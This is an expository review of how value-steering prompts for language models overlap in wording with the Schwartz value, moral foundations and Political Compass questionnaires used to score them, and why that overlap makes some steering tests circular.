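# Overlap between value-steering prompts and the questionnaires that score them

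## What the questionnaires measure and why a steering test can be circular

A value-steering prompt is text placed before a task that tells a language model to answer as a person with stated values. Researchers use these prompts to make a model stand in for a particular kind of survey respondent, or to find out how far its usual leanings will move. To check whether a prompt worked, they often give the model a questionnaire designed for people and compare its scores with and without the prompt. The three questionnaires that recur in this work are the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Political Compass test (PCT).

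A steering test can be circular when the prompt and the questionnaire describe the same values in nearly the same words. Suppose a prompt includes the lines "You value power. Social status matters to you, and so does control over other people." One PVQ item describes a man for whom it is important "to be in charge and tell others what to do", and the respondent rates how much this man is like him or her. If the model picks "very much like me", its score for power goes up. But the prompt nearly supplied that answer, and we can't tell from the score what the same model would do if a user asked it to divide a budget or settle a quarrel between colleagues.

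### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes a questionnaire for ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each item describes a person's goals in two sentences without naming the value. One item for power begins "It is important to him to be rich." Respondents choose one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", which are scored from 1 to 6.

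The 21-item PVQ has two items for each value, except universalism, which has three. The 40-item version has three to six items per value. The 57-item PVQ-RR follows a later theory that divides the same range of values into 19 narrower ones. Power, for example, is split into dominance over people, control of material resources, and "face", meaning the protection of one's prestige. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues tested this theory on 6,059 people in ten countries in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012).

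A value's raw score is the average of the answers to its items. Some people call nearly every portrait "like me", so researchers usually correct the scores, for instance by centring them, which means subtracting the respondent's average answer across the whole questionnaire. Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a score should show how much a value matters relative to the others. Centring also keeps a model that agrees with everything from scoring high on every value.

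Schwartz wrote some portraits straight from his definitions of the values, some by paraphrasing an older survey, and some by making its abstract terms concrete. A steering prompt that uses his definition of power ("Social status and prestige, control or dominance over people and resources") therefore shares a source with the items used to score it.

He also arranged the ten values in a circle, in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (side by side), benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, and opposite values conflict. For example, pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others. Two axes summarise the pattern. One sets power and achievement (self-enhancement) against universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence), and the other sets self-direction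 and stimulation (openness to change) against security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Among Israeli students, power scores on the PVQ correlated at +0.39 with achievement and −0.43 with universalism on a separate instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey. A prompt about power should therefore also shift the scores for other values in predictable directions. Centring complicates this slightly, because raising one value automatically lowers all the rest. But it lowers them equally, whereas the circle predicts that a power prompt will lower universalism much more than security.

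### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Political Compass test

The standard MFQ measures five concerns, or foundations, that people bring to moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its 30 scored items list considerations, such as "whether or not someone did something to betray their group", and respondents rate how relevant each is to deciding right and wrong. The other half are statements to agree or disagree with. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) score each foundation from 0 to 30 by adding six answers rated 0 to 5, and they include two extra questions to catch people who aren't paying attention. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care and 12.6 for purity.

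Researchers sometimes give models a different version of the questionnaire from the one people fill in. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, paired each item with a description of a person, told the model to choose a lettered option, and used the PVQ's "like me" scale for the MFQ as well. Six answers scored from 1 to 6 total between 6 and 36, so these totals are not comparable with the American averages.

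The PCT comes from the Political Compass, a website that dates from 2001, rather than from academic psychology. Its makers decided that a single left-right line suited economics but not social attitudes, so they added an authoritarian-libertarian scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (2024) describes the test as 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option.

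The site does not publish its scoring weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. The model predicted the coordinates of 50 held-out sets almost perfectly. Each axis runs from −10 to +10. Eighteen propositions affect only the economic axis, 43 affect only the social axis, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for a social item. A steering prompt that happens to echo two or three economic propositions can therefore shift a language model's economic coordinate noticeably.

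Debevc and colleagues also warn that random answers average out to (0, 0), the centre of the compass. A model steered towards centrism may therefore score there because it followed the prompt or because it answered at random. Always agreeing can push a respondent towards an edge.

### Why the items repeat themselves

Questionnaire designers ask about the same thing more than once because any single answer is noisy. A person may misread a word or have a bad morning, and averaging the answers to several similar questions cancels out some of that noise. For example, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* gives the initial item pool for the MFQ-2, a successor to the MFQ, in which "It bothers me to see someone get hurt" appears a line or two away from "When I see someone get hurt, I feel the urge to do something".

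The PVQ's scales differ in how much their items repeat one another. Schwartz says that he chose items to cover the different parts of each value, "not to measure a single concept redundantly", but some values have only one part. In the 40-item version, all three hedonism portraits are about enjoying oneself, while the four for tradition cover religion, custom, modesty and being content with what one has. Among the Israeli students, internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when items rise and fall together) was 0.79 for hedonism and 0.37 for tradition.

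Power falls in between. Two of its three portraits are about commanding people and the third is about money. In *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013) checked which items belong together. They found that the two items about commanding people formed a separate factor, and they set the wealth item apart as a possible separate value.

Repeated items are harmless or helpful when a person answers the questionnaire. But when a model is steered, a prompt that matches one item also matches the items that restate it, so a single coincidence of wording counts two or three times. The scale's high reliability, which is part of its appeal, then makes the overlap look like a robust result.

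### What a steering effect is

The simplest measure of success is a difference between two averages:

steering effect = (mean steered score on the target value's items) − (mean unsteered score on the same items)

Here is an invented example, with the three power portraits from the 40-item PVQ and the prompt about status and control over people.

| Power portrait | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
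| Wants to be rich | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Wants to be in charge | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Wants to make the decisions | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Mean | 2.33 | 5.33 | +3.00 |

A gain of three points on a six-point scale is large, but it is uneven across the portraits. The two that resemble the prompt rose by 3.5 on average, and the one about money, which the prompt never mentioned, rose by 2. Centring reduces the gain slightly. If the other 37 answers don't change, the average over all 40 items rises by 9/40, or about 0.23, so the centred effect is about 2.8.

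A prompt can overlap with a value's questionnaire items without naming the value. Lee and colleagues gave seven models random personas made only of demographic facts, such as age, occupation and religion. Answers about harm and fairness varied little, with around 90% falling on two adjacent options. But in the three models where the researchers could isolate the effect of religion, the average tradition score was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that stereotypes explain part of this difference. The definition of tradition is also relevant, because it includes the customs and ideas of a person's religion, so a prompt that states the persona's religion already supplies part of the answer.

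### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose the power prompt raises the power score by three points. One explanation is word matching. The prompt contains the phrase "control over other people", the item has similar wording, and the model chooses the answer that fits the text it was given.

A model can also answer by construct recognition, identifying which value an item measures even without shared words and giving the answer that the prompt implies for that value. The phrase "expensive things" doesn't repeat "status" or "control", but a model that classes the item as a power item will still score it high. This behaviour is more sophisticated than word matching but can be just as confined to questionnaires.

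The remaining explanation is consistent adoption, meaning that the model's output favours power wherever power is at stake, whether or not the situation resembles a test. "Adopted" describes only this pattern in the output, not whether the model holds convictions, which doesn't affect the question of overlap.

All three predict the same high score on the original questionnaire, which is why the score cannot choose between them. They part ways elsewhere.

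| Explanation | New items for the same value | A different questionnaire | Behaviour and free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Effect shrinks as shared wording disappears | Little effect unless its wording also overlaps | Little or none |
| Construct recognition | Effect holds while the items still give away their value | Effect holds if the purpose is easy to spot | Weak where nothing resembles a value test |
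| Consistent adoption | Effect holds | Effect holds, and related values move as the circle predicts | Effect appears wherever the value bears on the choice |

Writing new items is the easiest of these tests to run but the least conclusive, because a new portrait of a domineering boss is still easy to recognise as a portrait of power. Checking the results against Schwartz's circle of values is also inconclusive, since a model whose training text included his theory could reproduce the expected rise in achievement and fall in universalism by recognition alone. Recognition is not a fault in itself, as nobody can act on a value consistently without noticing when it is relevant. The way to separate the two explanations is to test whether the effect persists without the questionnaire.

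Correlations in people put a useful ceiling on how much a steered value should be expected to carry over to other measures. When the Israeli students filled in both the PVQ and the older survey, scores for the same value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation). Correlations with behaviour are weaker still. Power scores correlated at 0.42 with self-reported problems of domineering behaviour, and hedonism correlated at only 0.12 with alcohol use in a South African sample of 3,210 people. A steered model that shows a smaller effect on a second questionnaire, or none on one particular choice, has not failed for that reason alone. The fair comparison is with how far the same value carries over in people.

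### Older versions of the problem

A similar problem arises in experiments on people. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne observed that volunteers try to work out what an experiment is for and then, often without realising it, help it succeed. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics". One of his examples closely resembles a steering test. If an experimenter gives the same test before and after some treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected", especially when the test and treatment are obviously related. In one of his earlier studies, the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. Orne explained the volunteers' behaviour by their wish to be good subjects, but a steered model needs no such wish because its prompt gives the expected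 answer outright.

*Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (Slavin and Madden, 2009; journal version 2011) examines education trials whose tests covered material that only the experimental group had studied. For example, pupils who take Latin will beat other pupils on a Latin test, but this is no evidence that Latin improves their English. The paper takes its studies from reviews by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government-backed service that rates teaching programmes, and compares effect sizes in standard deviations.

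| Subject | Tests mirroring the teaching | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Reading | +0.51 | +0.06 |

These averages cover only seven mathematics studies and ten reading studies, some of which used just one kind of test. The gap was as wide among the studies that used both kinds.

In one of the reading trials, a program called Daisy Quest taught young children to hear the separate sounds in words. On a test built around the program's own content, its effect was +0.85 compared with children who got no such lessons, but −0.46 compared with children whose teacher taught the same content in person. Similarly, a steered model may look impressive next to an unsteered one, but the useful comparison is with a model that got the same information about the value in some other form.

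The Clearinghouse's leaders objected that alignment between teaching and test is a matter of degree, with no clear cutoff. Slavin and Madden replied that the cutoff is usually easy to find in practice. The objection looks stronger for prompts and questionnaires, since a prompt can share a word, a phrase or only a topic with an item.

A newer estimate of the gap is lower. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed pupils' answers item by item in 32 trials and found effects 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had written themselves. They also stress the opposite risk, that an independent test may be too far from what was taught to detect a real gain. Likewise, a questionnaire too far from the steering prompt can miss a real steering effect. Gilbert and Soland's argument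 for examining single items also applies to prompts. They cite a reanalysis of education trials in which dropping one item from one test cut the measured effect by 40%.

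## How Schwartz questionnaire wording enters steering prompts

Steering prompts vary widely in how much of the wording of Schwartz's questionnaires they contain. Some include a completed questionnaire. Others borrow phrases from a related questionnaire, quote Schwartz's definitions or list a few trait words. The prompts with the least overlap give only an age, a job and a hobby.

### A completed questionnaire

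Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, showed models a 40-item PVQ that a model under a steering prompt had already filled in. Such a form pairs lines like "to take care of people he/she is close to" with ratings from 1 to 6. To test whether a model can pick up a person's values from the answers alone, the researchers scored it on other questionnaires, about matters such as charity and everyday behaviour. Repeating the PVQ would have tested little more than copying.

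### Phrases from a sister questionnaire

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave models the 57-item PVQ-RR in a single conversation and asked whether the scores resembled one person's. With only the standard instructions, the answers either barely varied from run to run or contradicted one another, so the researchers tried several ways of assigning the model a persona. One of these, the Value Anchor, adds the words "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one of Schwartz's 19 values.

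The phrases come from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale. Lee, Sneddon, Schwartz and colleagues introduced it in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* because the evidence for the 19-value theory depended on one instrument, the PVQ-RR. On this forced-choice scale, people pick the most and least important values from a set, whereas the PVQ-RR lets them call every portrait "like me".

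Rozen and colleagues followed an approach from earlier work on personality prompts. They argue that the anchors share the PVQ-RR's concepts "yet do not refer directly to the value items" that the model then answers. But one of their two example anchors, "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution", differs only in verb form from the wording of a PVQ-RR item, which describes someone for whom it is important "to protect the natural environment from destruction or pollution".

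*AI and My Values* (2026) studies how well people think a chatbot infers their values from casual conversation. Its table of all 57 PVQ-RR items, each beginning "It is important to her", makes the comparison easy to extend.

| Value | Anchor in the prompt | Closest PVQ-RR items |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism (nature) | protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution | to protect the natural environment from destruction or pollution |
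| Power (resources) | having the power that money and possessions can bring | to have the power that money can bring |
| Hedonism | taking advantage of every opportunity to enjoy life's pleasures | to take advantage of every opportunity to have fun; to enjoy life's pleasures |
| Face | protecting your public image and avoiding being shamed | to protect her public image; that no one should ever shame her |
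| Conformity (interpersonal) | making sure you never upset or annoy others | never to annoy anyone; to avoid upsetting other people |
| Conformity (rules) | obeying all rules and laws | to obey all the laws; never to violate rules or regulations |
| Power (dominance) | having the authority to get others to do what you want | to have the power to make people do what she wants |
| Security (societal) | living in a safe and stable society | that her country is secure and stable |

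All 19 anchors share at least one content word, ignoring word endings, with a questionnaire item for the same value. The anchors for hedonism, face and interpersonal conformity each combine two items, so one line of the prompt supplies the answer to two of the three questions that score the value. Societal security is the loosest match in the table, but "stable" still appears in both the anchor and an item. The claim that the anchors don't refer to the items is true only in the sense that the phrases come from a different publication.

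The Best-Worst scale is a useful check on the PVQ-RR because people answer it by forced choice instead of by rating. If the 19 values still separate, the theory doesn't depend on rating scales, and keeping the content similar to the PVQ-RR's makes that comparison cleaner. A steering prompt that uses the scale's wording keeps the content but drops the forced choice, which made the scale an independent check.

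The nature phrase is older than the Best-Worst scale. It appears in the draft questionnaire that Schwartz and colleagues published in 2012, as do "public image" and the power "that money can bring". The simplest explanation is that the newer scale reuses wording that had worked.

Rozen and colleagues' appendices list the phrase about money under power-dominance and the one about authority under power-resources. These labels are almost certainly swapped, since Schwartz and colleagues split power into control over people (dominance) and control of resources. The table above corrects the swap. The prompts don't contain the labels, so the models' answers are unaffected. If the swap carried over into the analysis, it would shift two anchors by one place on the circle of values, which is a small error.

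An appendix to the paper gives three sample items for power-dominance, including "He prefers taking charge of situations and making decisions", but none of them is on the PVQ-RR list. If the models answered these paraphrases, the overlap for power was smaller than the table suggests. The paper's sample page for other values uses the standard wording, including "never to annoy anyone".

One defence of the Value Anchor is that it mentions only one of the 19 values, and Rozen and colleagues were mainly interested in the other 18. Scores for neighbouring values rose along with the anchored value's score, and scores for distant values fell. Shared wording can't easily explain why an anchor about nature would lower a score for wealth, but it can explain much of the rise in the anchored value's score. That rise also affects the correlations between values, because each value is the anchored one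 in some runs.

The Best-Worst list also has a twentieth phrase, "caring for the welfare of animals", for which the PVQ-RR has no scale. A prompt with this phrase would more fairly test whether an anchor spreads to related values, since no PVQ-RR item repeats it.

### Definitions of the values

The main prompts in Yehudai and colleagues' study use Schwartz's definitions of his ten original values. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then gives his definition almost word for word. The researchers chose definitions because they are short and come from an established theory. Prompts that only named the value produced the expected pattern of related and opposed values less consistently. The definitions might work better because they explain the value more fully, or because they give the model more text to match against the questions.

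Some of the prompts add terms to the definition of a value. Schwartz defines benevolence as preserving and enhancing the welfare of people one is often in contact with, and the prompt adds "being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal, and responsible". For conformity it adds "politeness, obedience, and self-discipline", and for security it adds a list that includes national security, social order and the "reciprocation of favors". In their review of the ten values, Schwartz and colleagues list all of these additions as items in the older Schwartz Value Survey, whose respondents rate abstract terms directly.

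The PVQ covers much of the same content in portraits. In the 40-item version, which Yehudai and colleagues used to measure values, the conformity portraits include one about politeness and one about obedience, and the benevolence portraits include one about forgiveness and one about loyalty to friends. A conformity prompt that mentions politeness and obedience therefore overlaps with the scoring items through both the definition and the old survey terms.

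The power and achievement prompts have no such list, which makes it risky to compare values within the same study. If conformity turned out to be easier to steer than achievement, that might be because the conformity prompt contained more of the questionnaire's wording.

### Trait words

In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince used three trait words for each value. Their power prompt describes "an individual who values power, characterised by dominance, riches, certainty". A reverse version says the individual does not value power and lists three words meant to express its absence. The format comes from earlier studies that used trait words to give models a personality.

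The researchers began with Schwartz's original list of value terms. *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026), which used the list in workshops, reprints it with its explanatory phrases. It lists "influential" and "successful" under achievement, and both words appear in Hyland and colleagues' achievement prompt. Under power, it defines "social power" as "control over others, dominance".

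Where the list was too short, Hyland and colleagues added synonyms and broader terms from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. For the reverse prompts, they added antonyms. They then used BERT, an older language model, to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They ranked the words by how close they were to the value and put the top three in the prompt. If a word fitted two values, it stayed with the closer one.

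As the researchers point out, a fixed rule like this keeps them from picking words after seeing which ones work. But it also pulls the prompt towards the scoring items, because the items are close to the value too. Cosine similarity, the measure they used, depends only on the angle between two embeddings. If a trait word is at angle *a* from the value and an item is at angle *b* from it, the angle between the word and the item must be between |*a* − *b*| and *a* + *b*.

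Suppose a questionnaire item is 40° from the value. A trait word 80° from the value is then between 40° and 120° from the item, while one 30° from the value is between 10° and 70° from it. The rule favors the second word, whose possible angles from the item are smaller. The words it discards might have described the value in terms the questionnaire doesn't use.

The words that survived show that the pull was real but uneven.

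| Value | Trait words in the prompt | Same words in PVQ-RR items |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | humble, custom, practice | "to be humble"; "the customs of a religion"; "the traditional practices of her culture" |
| Security | protection, safety, guard | "protect her health"; "personally safe and secure" |
| Achievement | influential, accomplishment, successful | "to be very successful" |
| Universalism | theological doctrine, wiseness, unity with nature | "to care for nature" |
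| Power | dominance, riches, certainty | none |
| Hedonism | moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity | none |

All three trait words for tradition appear in the questionnaire, although the PVQ-RR scores "humble" under humility, which the 19-value theory separates from tradition. The trait words for the four values missing from the table (self-direction, stimulation, conformity and benevolence) don't appear in those values' items. The prompts also include the value's name, so the power prompt overlaps with the questionnaire even though its trait words don't, because two of the dominance and resources items contain the word "power".

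For hedonism, the method chose "moral philosophy", a poor description of someone who likes to have fun. The phrase was probably included because hedonism is also a doctrine in ethics. The hedonism score still rose far above that of a neutral persona. The trait words are unlikely to have caused most of that rise, so the word "hedonism" itself probably did. A model that raises its answer to "to have a good time" because the prompt contains "hedonism" has linked the item to the value rather than matched words.

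Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words represent their values less well than others, and suggest having experts check them before use. This would improve the prompts, but it could also increase their overlap with the questionnaire. An expert asked to replace "moral philosophy" as a term for hedonism would very likely choose "pleasure", "enjoyment" or "fun", and the three PVQ-RR items for hedonism are about having a good time, enjoying life's pleasures and having fun.

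The instructions add to the problem. Hyland and colleagues' prompt, adapted from one by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, replaces the PVQ's usual "like me" question with an instruction to score how well each statement "reflects the personality style that has been given to you". The model is therefore told to compare each statement with a description a few lines above it. It can follow this instruction correctly by looking for similar words and ideas, regardless of how it would behave in other settings.

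### Descriptions that name no value

Rozen and colleagues also tested prompts that don't mention values. One asks the model to answer as a person of a given age and gender, "working in the field of [occupation]", who enjoys a particular hobby. The occupations come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and the hobbies from a set of activity cards. Another prompt has only a title and a surname, with surnames from five ethnic groups.

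Prompts like these share almost no wording with the PVQ-RR, but they can still convey values by association, as the tradition scores of Lee, Lee and Cho's religious personas suggested. A model can guess, for example, that a nurse and an investment banker differ in how much they value benevolence and wealth. Demographic details may produce the varied set of respondents that Rozen and colleagues wanted, but they make it hard to target a particular value, because researchers can't say in advance which score a given hobby should raise.

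Some of the overlap returns when a model writes the persona. Rozen and colleagues asked models for a persona of two or three sentences and gave no instructions about values. One persona was Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves spending time with friends and family and is "always up for a challenge". The word "challenge" also appears in Schwartz's definition of stimulation, "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life". Researchers who use generated personas as a low-overlap comparison should first check them for shared wording.

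### Why the overlap is hard to avoid

Careless copying explains only part of the overlap, because prompts and items often start from the same short definition, as with power. This is especially clear for face, which Schwartz and colleagues define as gaining security and power through "maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation". Two of the three PVQ-RR items for face are about protecting one's public image and never being humiliated. The Best-Worst anchor also mentions public image, as does the Schwartz Value Survey item "preserving my public image". A researcher who had never seen these questionnaires and wrote a prompt from the definition alone would probably use the phrase "public image" too.

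The format of the PVQ-RR makes this overlap worse. A table in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) shows that the 21- and 40-item versions of the questionnaire describe a person in two sentences, one about what is important to them and another about a goal or wish. The PVQ-RR keeps only the first, because people sometimes wanted to answer the two halves differently. Without the opening "It is important to her", each item is a phrase of a few words, as is a good definition of the value.

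The narrowness of the 19 values also makes overlap more likely. Schwartz and colleagues split the broad values partly so that the items for each one would be more alike and their scores more reliable. The split did improve reliability, which according to Schwartz averages 0.64 across the ten values of the 40-item version and 0.72 across the 19 values of the PVQ-RR, even though each of the 19 has only three items. But narrower values leave less room to describe a value without repeating an item. Someone writing a prompt about the original conformity value could choose among manners, obedience and self-control, while a prompt about conformity to rules can mention little except rules and laws.

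Researchers could reject any prompt phrase that appears in the questionnaire. Hyland and colleagues could easily have added this step to their ranking, and it would have removed "successful" and "custom". But a prompt that moves too far from the value's definition may steer towards something else, as "moral philosophy" might. A low score could then mean either that the model can't adopt the value or that the prompt never described it.

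Paraphrasing removes the shared words but can leave the shared meaning. For example, a prompt could describe someone who waits for the green light on an empty street at three in the morning. It would share no content word with the PVQ-RR items about rules, but it would still illustrate one of them, which describes a person for whom it is important "to follow rules even when no-one is watching".

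## How moral foundations and political labels enter steering prompts

A prompt can depend on a questionnaire without resembling any of its items. This happens when researchers try many prompts and keep the one that scores highest on the questionnaire. It also happens when a prompt contains a political label such as "left-libertarian", which shares almost no words with the propositions of the Political Compass test but names the quadrant of the test's chart where the score should fall.

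### Keeping the prompt that scores highest

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, looked for one-line prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, stress one moral foundation above the others. They list 25 candidates, including "You are a kind person" and "You believe in purity". For each foundation, they kept the prompt that most raised that foundation's MFQ score relative to the other four. The table shows the selected prompts, along with the results of a donation task described below.

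| Foundation | Prompt kept | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | You do not like to cause harm. | $88 |
| Fairness | You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | $108 |
| Loyalty | You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | $145 |
| Authority | You believe in traditional roles. | $98 |
| Purity | You believe that some people are more important than others. | $112 |
| (no prompt) | | $93 |

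Some of the losing candidates were close to MFQ items. "You are a team player" repeats a phrase from a loyalty item, and "You have respect for authority" shares its main words with an item about what children need to learn. The winning authority prompt also touches on two items, about the traditions of society and different roles for men and women.

The winning purity prompt has nothing to do with purity. Abdulhai and colleagues list almost the same sentence among their candidate prompts for authority, and they suggest that GPT-3's answers on authority and purity may be correlated. That could be right, but the only reason to call this sentence a purity prompt is that it scored well on six purity items.

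Suppose that a prompt's gain on the purity scale has two parts: how much it makes the model favour purity in general, and how well it suits these six items. Choosing the prompt with the highest total gain then tends to select one that suits the items unusually well. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across prompts, on average half of the chosen prompt's lead over a typical candidate comes from suiting the items. The lead also grows with the number of candidates. The best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 about 2.

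Repeating the questionnaire doesn't remove this luck. Abdulhai and colleagues asked each question 50 times and took the most common answer, which smooths out variation between runs, but every run uses the same six items.

The researchers ran one test that played no part in choosing the prompts. GPT-3 chatted with a fundraiser for Save the Children and, if it was willing to give, chose an amount between $10 and $250. The researchers repeated this 20 times per prompt. The amounts differed a good deal between prompts, so the prompts had some effect outside the questionnaire.

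It is much less clear that the moral foundations caused the effect. Care is the obvious foundation for a children's charity, but the care prompt led to slightly smaller donations than no prompt, a difference well within the variation between runs. The largest donations followed a sentence about dying for one's country. Abdulhai and colleagues write that they were less interested in the specific amounts than in the variation among them. But they did not predict a direction, so almost any set of differences would have looked like a success.

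### What later studies changed

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by rejecting prompts for their content before looking at their scores. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, wrote three descriptions of a Norwegian survey respondent. One gives only demographic facts, and another adds a reference to the welfare state. They excluded the third from their claims because it mentions the foundations directly or, in their words, "names the answer key".

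They also measured how far a model's five scores were from the averages of 1,282 Norwegians, rather than whether a score went up. Their measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to gaps in directions where people vary a lot. The welfare-state prompt reduced this distance from 3.65 to 2.05 for Google's Gemma 4. A prompt that only pushed every answer upwards would have failed this test, because Gemma's unsteered scores for care and fairness were already about six points above the Norwegian ones.

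Andersen and Dichas kept the MFQ itself, in Norwegian. They also used it to score two openly circular prompts, one describing a person who values care and fairness and the other a person who values loyalty, authority and purity. The gap between these prompts was 20 to 33 points out of a possible 60 in the three models that passed an attention check, but under 2 points in two models that failed it. They treat this gap as a sanity check, which is a good use for a circular test. Passing the sanity check proves little, but a model that fails it is probably ignoring the prompt.

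The attention check also showed that some models had average scores close to human ones only because they gave much the same answer to every item. In at least one model, the Norwegian persona shifted the scores and also made the model respond to the content of the items, so part of the persona's steering effect came from the model starting to engage with the questionnaire.

A model's score before steering also affects how large a steering effect can be. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports average MFQ ratings for models without a persona of 4.41 for fairness, 4.11 for care and only 1.95 for purity, on a scale that ends at 5. A prompt can therefore raise fairness by at most about 0.6, but purity by about 3. The demographic personas of Lee and colleagues barely changed answers about care and fairness but had more effect on loyalty,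 authority and purity. A large gain for purity and a small one for fairness might therefore not show which prompt was better.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered the model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of using prompts. To get a direction for care, for example, they averaged the activations for short scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios, including some in which someone only broke a social convention. The subtraction removes much of what the scenarios have in common, such as their format. They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content, without showing the model the labels.

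None of this requires MFQ items, but researchers must still choose which layer to change. Yu and colleagues chose it based on how the effect varied with steering strength, so their choice again depended on results. This is harmless if researchers choose the layer using one measure and calculate the reported effect using a different one.

### Prompts made from a moral dictionary

The Moral Foundations Dictionary is a list of words that researchers use to count moral language in text, so a prompt that borrows its words would make a high score easier to get on any measure based on word counts. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) used the dictionary to write prompts. Each prompt sets six foundations to HIGH or LOW and lists ten words for each. A persona with high fairness values "fair, equal*, justice,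 reciproc*, impartial*", with the dictionary's asterisks left in. The sixth foundation, liberty, isn't in the dictionary, so a language model supplied its words. The combinations of HIGH and LOW make 64 profiles.

Lekkerkerker scored the profiles on Schwartz's values instead of with the MFQ. Three small models rated 56 of these values, such as "Equality: equal opportunity for all", and then chose among six actions in each of 616 scenarios about the same values. In one scenario, the model runs a fellowship programme for aspiring politicians and decides how much weight to give candidates' track records.

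The prompts still share words with the new questionnaire. They contain "equal", "obedien", "clean", "independent" and "free", and the list of values includes Equality, Obedient, Clean, Independent and Freedom. In Lekkerkerker's heatmaps, answers about Authority switch with the prompt's authority setting, and answers about Freedom switch with its liberty setting. This pattern could come from the model consistently adopting the prompted values or from word matching.

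The scenarios come closer to a test of behaviour, although in each one the model must still choose the action that fits "your value on" the named value. Across all profiles, a model's rating of a value contradicted its choice of action in 13% of cases for Gemma 2, 36% for Llama 3.2 and 72% for Qwen 2.5. Moral profiles reduced Qwen's contradictions in 45 of the 64 combinations, but Qwen had the most room to improve because it contradicted itself in 480 of the 616 scenarios without a profile. For each of the other two models, at most a quarter of the profiles helped. These models have only one to three billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

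### Labels that name the answer

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a bare label. They had seven models take the PCT as each of 200,000 people described in a short text, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. They then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. The table shows the average shift. Positive numbers mean a move to the right on the economic axis or towards the authoritarian end of the social axis.

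| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
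| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved the three largest models by about 5 points on the economic axis and 7 on the social one. The left-libertarian label had less effect, partly because most of the personas were already left-libertarian. It even moved three of the small models to the right economically. A small exploratory run with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern.

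The results for small models are fragile. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) had tested the four small models with the same collection of personas. There, the left-libertarian label moved Mistral 2.18 points to the left economically, but in the later study it moved Mistral 0.68 points to the right. This economic shift reversed direction for all four models. The later study used cleaned-up persona descriptions, which may explain the difference. The right-authoritarian shifts went in the intended direction in both studies.

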